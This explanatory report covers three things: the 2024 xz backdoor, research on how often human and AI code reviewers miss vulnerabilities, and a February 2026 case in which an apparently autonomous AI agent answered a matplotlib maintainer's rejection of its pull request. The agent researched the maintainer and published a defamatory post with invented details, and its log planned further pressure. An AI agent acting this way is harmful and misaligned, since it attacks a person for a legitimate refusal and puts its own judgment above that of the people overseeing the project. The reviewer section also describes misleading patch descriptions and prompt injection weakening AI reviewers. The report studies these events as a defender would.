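In a comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), Freund described running small speed tests and wanting the computer to be as idle as possible. The login program was using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the login attempts were failing at once because the usernames were wrong. Cox attributes these attempts, which helped expose the backdoor, to unrelated attackers who constantly guess passwords on any machine connected to the internet. Popular accounts say instead that Freund noticed a slow login, and Mastronardi (2026) named a book about the attack, *Half a Second*, after the delay.

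Freund traced the activity to the xz library and then remembered an odd Valgrind error from automated database tests a few weeks earlier. In a report to the oss-security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund showed that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new version and 0.3 seconds without it.

Freund first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's copy, and wrote to Debian's security team. Freund would normally have reported the problem to the xz project next, but decided against it because the project itself seemed to be involved. A report there would have reached Jia Tan. Debian withdrew the new version on 28 March, and Freund published the findings the next day.

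Freund said the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences". Freund was using a version of Debian that already had the new xz release, was doing work in which a little background activity mattered, and knew how to trace it. Other people had seen symptoms weeks before, but they had no reason to distrust a maintainer who answered promptly and sent a fix.

### What code review could have caught

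The backdoor had two main parts, stored in different places. Most of it was in the public repository, inside data files that appeared to be for testing. A compression library needs many such files, including damaged ones, and people can't read them the way they read source code. According to project notes written long before Jia Tan arrived, many of these files had no better source than the files themselves.

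The second part was a short set of instructions that activated the first while a distribution was building xz. Jia Tan put these instructions only in the release archives, the packaged files that distributions download, so a reviewer who read every line in the repository would not have seen them. Collin says that the instructions were never in the repository and that the test files are harmless without them.

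Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed an extra file, but it would not necessarily have looked suspicious. Cox points out that the archive contained several legitimate generated files of the same kind, so a reviewer would also have had to know what the file should contain.

Review had a better chance of catching the part of the backdoor in the repository, because a second person could have refused data files that came without an explanation of how to recreate them. Collin seems to have moved towards such a rule, since according to the review notes, one harmless leftover of the attack can be used if somebody supplies proper test files and the program that generates them.

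One malicious change was in ordinary readable text. In late February 2024, Jia Tan's code disabled a safety feature that limits what xz can do on a computer. The project's history names Collin as the person who committed it. Cox considered whether Jia Tan had forged Collin's name, but thought it more likely that Collin, a careful maintainer who knew the program better than anyone, had missed a tiny error. Collin later reported no signs of forgery.

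Jia Tan needed nobody's approval to publish a release, because an xz maintainer could merge a change, build the archive and sign it alone. Collin and Jia Tan had each signed their own releases, which later helped investigators tell them apart, but a signature only proves who made a release, not that it is safe.

### How far it spread and who was responsible

The backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on an affected machine without logging in. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis in which nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz. That number is a poor measure of the attack's scope, which depended on the link between xz and OpenSSH. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS don't make that link, so the backdoor could not reach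 their login programs.

The affected releases went mostly to people who test new software. Debian had them in its unstable and testing editions, and Red Hat confirmed that they had reached the Fedora 40 beta and Rawhide, Fedora's development edition. Red Hat later described the affected systems as a very limited set and said there was no evidence of further tampering, but it still reinstalled every company machine running those versions. Debian rebuilt the computers it uses to build packages, and Ubuntu delayed a beta release by a week.

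Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. *XZ Utils Backdoor* adds that nobody has seen the code the attacker meant to run, so the attacker's purpose is unknown. In August 2025 the security company Binarly still found the backdoor in at least 35 ready-made system images that anyone could download. Debian chose to leave its own images up as historical development versions.

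Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind Jia Tan. Fortune (2024) wrote soon after the discovery that the backdoor was probably a state-sponsored operation, and the security researcher Dave Aitel thought it fitted the pattern of a group believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service. Neither suggestion has been confirmed, and Mastronardi argues that the operator may never be identified.

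The cost of the attack doesn't show whether a state was behind it, because a well-funded criminal group could also have afforded it. In *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), Cox estimates that two years of a competent engineer's time would cost less than a million dollars, and the backdoor perhaps another million. The patience of the operation fits a state better, but that is a weak basis for naming one. Some people looked for clues to Jia Tan's location in the time zones recorded with each change. In his notes, Collin offers mundane explanations for the oddities, such as the two maintainers agreeing that one would record a change under the other's name.

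Estimates of how close the attack came to success also vary. *XZ Utils Backdoor* says the code was weeks away from entering Debian and Red Hat Linux, while Cox writes that a few more months would have put it on sensitive systems worldwide. Cox also doubts that people would find the first major attack of this kind by accident within weeks, and suggests that they either were extremely lucky or have missed others. In a 2026 MIT lecture, *Open-Source Supply Chain Security*, Cox was still asking where the next xz attack was and whether everyone had missed it.

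### The warning of April 2024

On 15 April 2024, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, warned that the xz backdoor might not be an isolated case. In *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (2024), their leaders Robin Bender Ginn and Omkhar Arasaratnam described a series of similar emails sent to OpenJS under different names. The senders urged OpenJS to update a popular project to fix critical vulnerabilities but didn't say which ones. They also asked to become maintainers, although they had contributed little. OpenJS gave none of them access.

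OpenJS saw a similar pattern at two other JavaScript projects that it doesn't host, and reported it to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The foundations didn't name the projects or say who had sent the messages. As in the approach to Collin, the senders used several names and pushed for control, but these attempts were much cruder, since Jia Tan had earned a place through months of work. They may have been failed attacks by other people, or the senders may only have been pushy.

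Ginn and Arasaratnam listed warning signs, including endorsements from unknown accounts, false urgency and files that people can't read. They also advised maintainers to notice when an exchange makes them feel inadequate or feel that they are not doing enough for the project. This advice closely fits the emails to Collin, but it is harder to apply to Jia Tan's own conduct because, as Przymus and Durieux point out, a patient attacker can look just like an enthusiastic and skilled newcomer.

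### Proposed remedies

xz had two maintainers when the attack took place, and the second was the attacker. Adding a second maintainer is the most obvious remedy for a project that depends on one tired person, but the number of maintainers matters less than whether one of them can act alone. Ginn and Arasaratnam recommend that a second developer review each change before the merge, even when it comes from a maintainer. Someone else would then have had to review Jia Tan's changes to the repository, though only a similar rule for releases would have covered the archive. They also suggest that projects periodically check whether they know their maintainers, for example from meetings or events, which would make a false identity harder to keep up.

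Few small projects can follow this advice, because it requires people they don't have. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* was still proposing review by several parties in March 2026. After the attack, a long-standing Gentoo contributor became xz's second maintainer, but by October 2026 the project was back to one regular contributor.

Reproducible releases address the gap between the source and the archive. If anyone can create the same archive from the public source, an unexpected difference is a warning. The archive itself has to be compared with the repository. A distribution that only checked its finished program against the downloaded archive would have missed the backdoor, because a program built faithfully from Jia Tan's archive would still have contained it. An attacker could respond by putting the trigger in the repository too, but reviewers would then at least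 have a chance to read it.

Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on the day Debian withdrew it, and the Haiku operating system did the same two days later. The Go project has made its releases fully reproducible, so anyone can check the published programs against the source. Cox wrote in 2025 that many promising defences were still not universally used. Other developers have worked on the link that made xz useful to the attacker. Przymus and Durieux report that systemd was reducing its dependencies and that OpenSSH was looking for ways to make the distributions' patches unnecessary.

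Funding addresses the earliest step, when Collin had too little time and accepted a stranger's help. Cox argues that underfunding enabled the attack as much as any technical detail did, and that a fairly small investment in xz could have prevented it. This is plausible but hard to test. Money might have paid for a trusted colleague, but it would not have cured Collin's health problems, and he could also have used it to hire Jia Tan.

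In their warning, the foundations pointed to existing sources of money, including Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund and Alpha-Omega, a programme that Microsoft, Google and Amazon pay for. The October 2026 count suggests that little of this money has reached xz. Collin opened an account for donations in January 2025, but people in Finland can't use it because of the country's fundraising law.

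## How often reviewers miss harmful code

After the xz attack, the OpenSSF and the OpenJS Foundation recommended that a second developer review every change before it is merged. How much this helps depends on how often reviewers notice harmful code. Researchers usually measure this by giving people code with known flaws and counting how many they find. In two such experiments, between 3% and 65% of participants found a given flaw without being told to look for security problems. The best AI reviewers found about three quarters of the flaws in a 2026 test, but AI reviewers also object to sound code.

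Nearly all of these measurements concern honest mistakes, so they are a weaker guide to how often reviewers would catch code written to get past review.

### Experiments with human reviewers

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small program for running websites. None of them found all seven known vulnerabilities. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, rates the same reviewers' overall effectiveness as low and reports large individual differences that experience and education did not explain. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of findings could come from careful reading or from a habit of flagging anything doubtful.

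These reviewers knew they were looking for vulnerabilities, and they had a whole program to search. A maintainer usually has a much shorter patch to read but no particular reason to suspect it. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested reviewers in conditions closer to a maintainer's. Its 146 participants, most with at least three years of professional experience, agreed to take part in a study of code review but did not know it was about security. Each reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays.

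The researchers added an ordinary bug to the code, along with one of two vulnerabilities chosen at random. One was an SQL injection, in which a program copies what a user types into a database command, letting the user change what the command does. Textbooks have long used it as an example. The other was a missing check on a number, which let users enter a negative amount and benefit from it.

Of the 80 participants who received the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the 66 who received the unchecked number found that flaw (21%, although the paper's text gives 18%). Both flaws come from trusting user input and have similar fixes. Participants who spotted the SQL injection often said it was common or they had seen it before, so familiarity probably explains much of the difference.

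The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 more people found the SQL injection and 7 more found the unchecked number, but 60 of the 146 never found the flaw in their code. Everyone who looked again had been warned, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

A later experiment separated the two effects by giving the instructions before the review. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 150 participants to four groups. All reviewed the same 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two vulnerabilities: it could write passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with an outdated algorithm.

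| Instructions | Participants | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security problems, using a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security problems, using a 7-item checklist written for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

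Braz and colleagues describe participants who were told to focus on security as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is a ratio of odds (finds divided by misses), which makes the effect sound larger than it was. Across the two flaws combined, the instruction raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%, a little over fourfold, which is still a large effect for one sentence of instruction and a definition.

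The checklists did not measurably help, even though both had items that pointed to the two flaws. A checklist can remind reviewers to check how a program protects passwords, but they also have to know which algorithms are weak. One participant with a checklist looked at the outdated algorithm and judged it a good choice.

Reviewers seem to have missed many of the other problems because they weren't focusing on security. Participants without security instructions often said they had concentrated on other things, such as readability. One said they "would assume there would be some separate security assessment". The survey and interviews in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) are consistent with this: most developers did not at first mention security when describing what they look for in a review.

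The experiments don't show whether the instruction also raises the number of false alarms, because all the code participants reviewed was flawed. Each participant also did only one review, whereas a maintainer who reads a security reminder before every patch may soon stop noticing it.

The participants may not have been typical reviewers. In the 2022 experiment, 357 of the 522 people who opened the study did not finish it, and those who did may have been more conscientious than average. They reviewed unfamiliar code that nobody would ever use, and their reward was a five-dollar donation to charity. Braz and colleagues point out that developers may pay more attention to projects they work on every day, where more is at stake.

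Both experiments also show that researchers can study code review without hiding from participants that they are in a study. The participants consented, and the researchers concealed only the focus on security and explained the flaws afterwards. However, people may read more carefully than usual when they know somebody will look at their review.

### Flaws caught and missed in Chromium OS

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied past reviews by developers of Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's laptop operating system. They searched the comments in 404,878 reviews for security-related words, read the matches, and identified 516 reviews in which somebody had caught a vulnerability. To find missed vulnerabilities, they took 239 that the project had fixed later and traced them to 374 changes that reviewers had approved.

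These numbers do not give a detection rate. The 516 catches include only those that reviewers discussed in words the researchers searched for, and the 374 misses include only flaws that somebody eventually found. The sample is more useful for comparing types of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it | Share caught in this sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 100% |
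| Failing to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Poor coordination between simultaneous tasks | 109 | 13 | 89% |
| Weak control over who may do what | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Using a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 5% |
| Failing to check that data is authentic | 0 | 13 | 0% |

Reviewers did well with flaws they could recognise from a few lines of code, but badly with those that required running the program or understanding how distant parts of it worked together. They missed 62 of the 65 flaws of the type that includes use-after-free flaws, which the Minnesota researchers tried to plant in the Linux kernel. The method may exaggerate some of these differences, because reviewers' comments on some types of flaw are more likely to contain one of the search words. But only a very large distortion could account for the gap between 95% and 5%.

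Paul and colleagues also found that reviewers were more likely to catch a flaw when the review took longer and when they had handled a larger share of the file's earlier reviews. They were less likely to catch it when the change affected many directories. The finding about earlier reviews suggests that maintainers who know their code have an advantage over the outsiders in the experiments, although the study did not compare the two groups directly.

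Developers who had done more reviews overall were less likely to catch a vulnerability. Paul and colleagues suggest fatigue, lack of time or a lack of specialist security skills as possible reasons. The busiest reviewers may also receive the most difficult changes. Records of past reviews are not enough to establish the cause, because nobody assigned the reviewers at random.

Reviewers also did slightly better when they and the author had often reviewed each other's work, possibly because they had learned which mistakes that colleague tends to make. Such familiarity might not help against a patient attacker like Jia Tan.

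### What AI reviewers find

AI tools now provide the only visible review for many pull requests that AI agents open, so the tools' detection rates also matter. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025), an early study, tested GitHub's tool on samples of vulnerable code from open-source projects. The tool often missed serious flaws, including SQL injections, and mostly commented on minor matters such as style and spelling.

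Newer models do much better. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities into nine widely used projects, including Firefox. Each model could read the change, its description and the rest of the project's code, but not the project's history or later reports about the flaw. To get credit, a model had to explain what caused the vulnerability, not just locate it.

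The models' detection rates ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three quarters of the flaws, too close to rank reliably. These four also found about half of the harder flaws, which few other models found, compared with at most a fifth for the rest.

The projects had accepted all 265 changes, so their own checks had missed these flaws. A model that finds three quarters of them could greatly help human reviewers. But the test contains no flaws that people caught before the merge, and a model might miss some of those. So the results do not show whether an AI reviewer could replace a human one, or which would do better on a typical set of patches.

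The grading is also somewhat uncertain, because Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answers and was one of the models tested. A second model agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts on the flawed changes. When the researchers checked 25 of the disagreements themselves, they agreed with Opus on 21. But both judges came from Anthropic, so comparing their verdicts would not reveal a bias they shared.

In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. Such a report might lead a maintainer to the real problem, or it might lead them to fix something else and merge the patch with the vulnerability still in it.

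In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer with more than 300,000 installations on GitHub, on 31 vulnerable pull requests. CodeRabbit objected strongly enough to block 24 of them (77%) but identified the actual vulnerability in only 16 (52%). In an example from a real project, a change let users reach other projects' data. A reviewer blocked it over an unrelated problem with how the program displayed secrets, and fixing that problem would have left that data exposed.

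CodeRabbit had the most trouble when a necessary security check was missing. It blocked 9 of 14 such pull requests but identified the missing check in only 3. It also identified none of the seven vulnerabilities that required evidence from files outside the change. Human reviewers of Chromium OS had a similar weakness, which suggests that such flaws are hard for both people and AI to find.

Chen and colleagues also built their own reviewer, PRGuard, which looks for evidence elsewhere in the project before it reports a vulnerability. Using a DeepSeek model, it identified 22 of the 31 flaws. But PRGuard had originally discovered 12 of the 31 itself, using a different model. On the other 19, PRGuard and CodeRabbit each identified 12, so PRGuard's whole lead came from the flaws it had originally discovered, which were likely to favour it.

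### False alarms and misleading descriptions

An AI reviewer that blocked every patch would catch every harmful one but be useless to a maintainer, so Chen and colleagues also tested PRGuard on 50 harmless pull requests. It wrongly blocked four (8%) with one model and five (10%) with another. CodeRabbit blocked none of the six harmless pull requests it received, but that sample is too small to show much. A reviewer that wrongly blocked 30% of harmless changes would still have about a one in eight chance of passing all six.

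Even a false-alarm rate of 8% could be a heavy burden, because most patches are harmless. If one patch in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer with that rate would wrongly block about 80 harmless patches for every harmful one it received. But the rate may be lower for everyday patches, because the 50 test cases were complete fixes for vulnerabilities and so changed sensitive code.

Yang and colleagues did not calculate a false-alarm rate, because a report that does not match the known flaw may describe another real one. But they found that models often wrote nearly the same report about a change after a fix had removed its flaw. A maintainer who received the second report would have to work out that the flaw no longer existed.

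Attempts to tune AI reviewers for security have had mixed results. Yang and colleagues compared models with and without software that guides them through a security review. OpenAI's version lowered the detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the model more often reported nothing. Anthropic's version raised the rate by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but cost more and produced more reports to read. A project with one tired volunteer might reasonably prefer fewer reports, even if that meant missing more flaws.

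A patch's description can also affect how many flaws an AI reviewer catches. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that all six AI models tested caught fewer flaws when a description presented the code as secure. Claude Opus 4.5 was the least affected. This is a serious weakness, because the person who sends a patch normally writes its description. None of the experiments with human reviewers varied the description, so they do not show whether people have the same weakness.

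Chen and colleagues designed PRGuard to treat the description, comments and tests in a pull request as claims to check against the code. They acknowledge that prompt injection could still mislead the underlying model.

### Accidental and deliberate flaws

The flaws in Chromium OS and in the 265 changes that Yang and colleagues collected were honest mistakes. In their two experiments, Braz and colleagues planted the flaws, but they imitated common mistakes and did not try to hide them. They also ran trials to see how many people found the flaws, so that they could avoid ones that were too easy or too hard. The detection rates therefore partly reflect the researchers' choices, and the comparisons between groups are more informative than the rates.

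Chen and colleagues call their vulnerable pull requests malicious, but the flaws did not come from attackers. Some were left over from incomplete fixes, some came from undoing all or part of a real fix, and the rest were undiscovered flaws in real projects. The test shows how well a reviewer identifies such flaws, but not how well they would do against someone trying to avoid detection.

Deliberate flaws could be harder to catch than these results suggest, because an attacker can choose a flaw that reviewers are likely to miss, while honest mistakes vary in how easy they are to spot. But malicious code has to do something useful for the attacker, which may require additions that are hard to explain, like the data files in the xz attack.

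Real attacks don't establish how often reviewers miss harmful code, because people can only count the attacks they know about. A reader caught an AI agent's malicious pull request in July 2026, but no one knows how many similar requests other readers have missed. The Minnesota patches came closest to a field test with deliberate flaws and unsuspecting maintainers, but there were only three of them.

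### A worked example with two reviewers

A small chance of missing one harmful patch adds up over many attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that two people review every patch, each catches 90% of harmful patches, and a patch gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, so that one reviewer missing a patch doesn't change the chance that the other misses it, a harmful patch has a 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, chance of passing.

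If an attacker sends 20 harmful patches and the outcomes are independent of each other, the chance that the reviewers stop all 20 is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore about 18%. The table gives the same calculation for reviewers who catch 60% of harmful patches and for projects with only one reviewer.

| Each reviewer catches | Reviewers | Chance that one harmful patch passes | Chance that at least one of 20 passes |
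|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 1% | 18% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% | 88% |
| 60% | 2 | 16% | 97% |
| 60% | 1 | 40% | More than 99.9% |

The second reviewer makes a large difference in this calculation, but real reviewers tend to miss the same things. Suppose 90% of harmful patches are so obvious that everyone catches them, and the other 10% are so obscure that nobody does. Each reviewer still catches 90%, but the second adds nothing, and 10% of harmful patches pass instead of 1%. Most real cases probably lie in between.

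This overlap can be strong. Yang and colleagues tested eight models on 265 flaws, and all eight missed the same 23. Four of the models each missed about a quarter of the flaws, and the weakest missed 67.5%. If the misses had been independent, the expected number of flaws missed by all eight would have been below one, even if the other four had all done as badly as the weakest.

Human reviewers can miss the same flaws for similar reasons. Two developers with the same training may both be unfamiliar with a type of flaw, and both read the same description of the patch. The second may also read less carefully if a trusted colleague has already approved it. In Chromium OS, Paul and colleagues found no clear link between the number of reviewers and the chance of catching a vulnerability. Extra reviewers may still help, since developers may ask more people to look at difficult changes, which would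 hide any benefit. Earlier studies that Braz and colleagues summarise disagree on whether more reviewers make software more secure.

A second reviewer should help most when their strengths differ from the first reviewer's. A maintainer who understands the project might work well with an AI model that can search the whole codebase, but none of these studies measured how many flaws the two would miss together.

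Repeated attempts aren't independent either. Once maintainers catch a harmful patch, they may reject everything else from the same sender and recheck patches they already accepted, as the kernel developers did after they came to suspect the University of Minnesota. This makes 20 attempts on one project less likely to succeed than the calculation implies. Attempts on 20 separate projects are closer to independent, unless the maintainers warn each other. But a rejected sender can try again, as Wu and Lu noted.

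Similar patches may also succeed or fail together. If all 20 contain a type of flaw that the reviewers know well, probably none will pass, and if the reviewers have never heard of it, many might. If the 20 attempts always have the same outcome but the two reviewers' misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1% instead of 18%. If the reviewers always miss the same patches but the attempts are independent, the chance is 88%. All of these figures assume that each reviewer catches 90% of harmful patches, so even knowing individual reviewers' detection rates accurately would leave a project's overall risk very uncertain.

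## An AI agent's public attack on a matplotlib maintainer, February 2026

In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a harmless patch to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the task was meant for human newcomers. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Its operator, who remains anonymous, later said nobody had told it to do this.

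### The patch and the refusal

Shambaugh described the incident in a series of four posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In the first, which Longterm Wiki reproduces in part, he explains that matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month and that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions. The maintainers had responded by requiring a human in the loop for any new code who can show that they understand the change.

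The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source agent software. On 10 February it submitted a pull request for a task that Shambaugh had put on the project's public list. The task was to substitute faster alternatives for a function that joins lists of numbers into a table. According to the agent's own account, *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), it replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files. The automated tests failed almost at once because the replacement doesn't work for every shape of data. The agent then cut the patch to nine replacements in four files, which passed.

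The agent reported that the new code took 13.18 microseconds, 36% less than the 20.63 the old code took. At that rate, a program would have to run the code about 134,000 times to save one second.

Shambaugh closed the pull request without a technical review. He wrote that the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the task was "intended for human contributors". In his first post, he describes the closure as routine.

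### The blog post and the apology

*Two Hours of War* (2026), a log on the agent's website, lists its next steps under the heading "Counterattack". The agent searched GitHub for Shambaugh's contributions and found at least seven accepted patches that made matplotlib faster. One had brought a 25% improvement, and the agent presented the contrast with its own 36% as hypocrisy. It then published a post of about 1,100 words on its website and linked to it from the closed pull request.

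The post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", attributed the refusal to ego, insecurity and fear of competition. Shambaugh says it also used personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as fact. The agent's log included plans to watch for his response, perhaps appeal to the other maintainers, and document future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

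Shambaugh replied on the pull request that the agent should have asked for an explanation if it disagreed with the decision. He wrote that such personal attacks would normally bring an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how this new situation developed. The discussion spread widely online, and the maintainers locked the thread, according to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*.

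Within about a day the agent published an apology, which began "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer". Mossdorf's *WTF* quotes the agent's promises to read projects' guidelines more carefully and to focus on the work and not the people. The agent kept sending pull requests to other projects. The attack seems to have stayed online. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) described it as removed, but Mossdorf could still read it some days later.

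### Whether to judge the code on its merits

The agent's main argument was that maintainers should judge code by its quality, whoever wrote it. Many people agreed. Shambaugh estimated, without counting, that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly in discussions where someone had linked directly to its post.

The argument has some force, because users benefit from faster code whoever wrote it, and a rule about authorship will turn away some good patches. But maintainers have to review a patch to find out whether it is good, which takes the time that the rule is meant to save. A human who understands the change can do some of that checking before a maintainer sees it. The agent had first changed 52 places without checking that the replacement worked in each, and had relied on the project's tests to catch the mistake.

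Shambaugh also explained that the task existed to teach beginners how to contribute. He had spent longer describing it and measuring the possible gain than the change itself would have taken him. The project accepts this extra work because a newcomer who completes an easy task may learn something and stay. Shambaugh considers the effort wasted on an agent that won't be around later.

The maintainers later decided the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged the change from anyone. A reader posting as John thought this undermined the argument about beginners, since a human newcomer would have wasted their time too. John also thought a technical rejection would have avoided the quarrel. The task seems to have been a poor choice for a beginner, but the maintainers only found that out in further discussion, and a person could still have learned from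 the feedback, as another reader, Iori, replied.

### What the operator said

The operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously about six days after the attack. In the extracts Shambaugh published, the operator describes the agent as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. Its task was to find bugs in such projects, fix them and open pull requests. The operator also told it to schedule its own work, reply to GitHub comments, and blog often so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

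By the operator's own account, the agent had minimal supervision. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. (The operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing.) After the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it, "you should act more professional".

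The operator ran the agent on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not the people the agent wrote about. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God", and its instructions were to have strong opinions, push back, not let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it, and not be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, because people usually need elaborate tricks to make a model behave badly. The file was in plain English and didn't mention attacking anyone.

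It is unclear who wrote each line of the file. OpenClaw's standard version includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator didn't know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech had appeared. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like a model's writing. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote several lines and the agent added or changed others.

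### Evidence for and against human direction

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person posing as an agent wrote the post or prompted a chatbot to write it.

The account's activity makes the last of these unlikely. With help from a reader, Robert Lehmann, Shambaugh collected the account's public GitHub record and found that it had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. The research and the long posts also followed each other faster than a person could have managed by hand, and their style differed from that of the operator's statement.

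This is good evidence that software wrote and published the post, but little evidence of whether the operator asked for it. The operator could have requested the post in one short message, and the agent could have done the rest at the same speed. Daniel Feenberg wrote in a comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but he also noted that it is easy to prompt an agent into such behaviour.

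The evidence on the operator's role is weaker. The personality file fits the attack, and the agent and the operator published matching versions of the file, although the agent's copy lacked the last few lines. The agent also wrote on GitHub that its guidance to stop arguing with maintainers came after the incident. But in the same comment the agent was confused about who had deployed it, and the operator controlled both the agent and the website, so these sources aren't independent.

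Shambaugh counts the apology as evidence against a deliberate provocation, and he takes the fact that the post stayed up afterwards as a sign that no operator was present. Both points are weaker if the operator's advice to be more professional came before the apology. In that case the operator already knew about the criticism, may have prompted the apology, and chose to leave the post up. The operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

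Records of the operator's messages could settle the question, but only the agent's public activity is available. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, so the records are probably gone.

The operator's account is more likely true than not, on present evidence. But a person had told the agent to answer criticism publicly without asking first. If the operator is telling the truth, nobody chose Shambaugh as a target, but the operator had given up the chance to stop the post before it appeared.

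Shambaugh argues that the agent's exact degree of autonomy matters less than people think, because either way somebody can now produce a personal attack with little effort and without being traced. A reader posting as ag disagreed, and thought that blaming the software lets people escape responsibility for what they do with it. The degree of autonomy may make little difference to the person attacked, but it matters more for prevention. Requiring approval before an agent publishes anything would stop an accidental attack but not one the operator wanted.

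### Pressure on the freedom to refuse

The patch contained nothing malicious, so even perfect detection of harmful code would not have prevented the attack. In his first post, which Willison quotes, Shambaugh described the attack as an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". The agent had tried to damage his reputation for refusing its code. If such pressure can get a harmless patch accepted, it could do the same for a harmful one, and a maintainer who expects a public attack after each refusal may approve doubtful changes to avoid it.

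The accounts that wrote to Lasse Collin before the xz attack also pressured a maintainer, but they complained about the state of the project and pressed him to share control. The matplotlib agent researched one person and used what it found in a public attack. An operator doing this deliberately could run many agents, each investigating a different maintainer.

The pressure failed. The maintainers did not merge the patch, and Shambaugh kept his role and received a lot of public support. He considers himself unusually well prepared. He knew his attacker was an AI agent, so he did not have to worry that an obsessive stranger might want to hurt him. He had used such tools himself, had removed his personal information from data brokers' sites, and had time to write a detailed reply the same day. A maintainer without these advantages might have found it easier to give in.

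Shambaugh also feared lasting damage, because other AI systems might find the post and repeat its claims. There is no evidence that this has harmed him so far, but the technology site Ars Technica soon covered the attack using quotations he had never written, which it admitted came from an AI tool. Shambaugh guesses that the tool invented them because his blog blocks AI systems from reading it. The site retracted the article, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* records.

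### An agent with no known owner

Shambaugh could get a correction from Ars Technica because it had a name and a reputation to protect. Its reporter apologised and took responsibility. At first, he had nobody to complain to about the agent. He could argue with it in public, but an apology from the agent did not bind whoever was running it.

The project could have banned the agent's account, which would have stopped further pull requests to matplotlib but left the post online. GitHub had more power, since it hosted both the account and the agent's website. It told The Register that it allows automated accounts if the account holder gives a valid email address and accepts responsibility for what the account does. It did not say whether the holder must answer complaints, and it offered no procedure beyond its usual process for reporting abuse. The Register emailed the address linked to the account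 and received no reply.

Legal action would have run into the same difficulty. In the earlier disputes The Register describes over false statements by ChatGPT, complainants could at least direct their claims at OpenAI. Shambaugh didn't know who ran the agent or which company's model had written the post.

He therefore appealed to the operator in public, offering anonymity and proposing a way to prove ownership of the account. Once the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and by the time of his fourth post its GitHub account was inactive. He had asked GitHub to keep the account visible as a public record. He also found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them, because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

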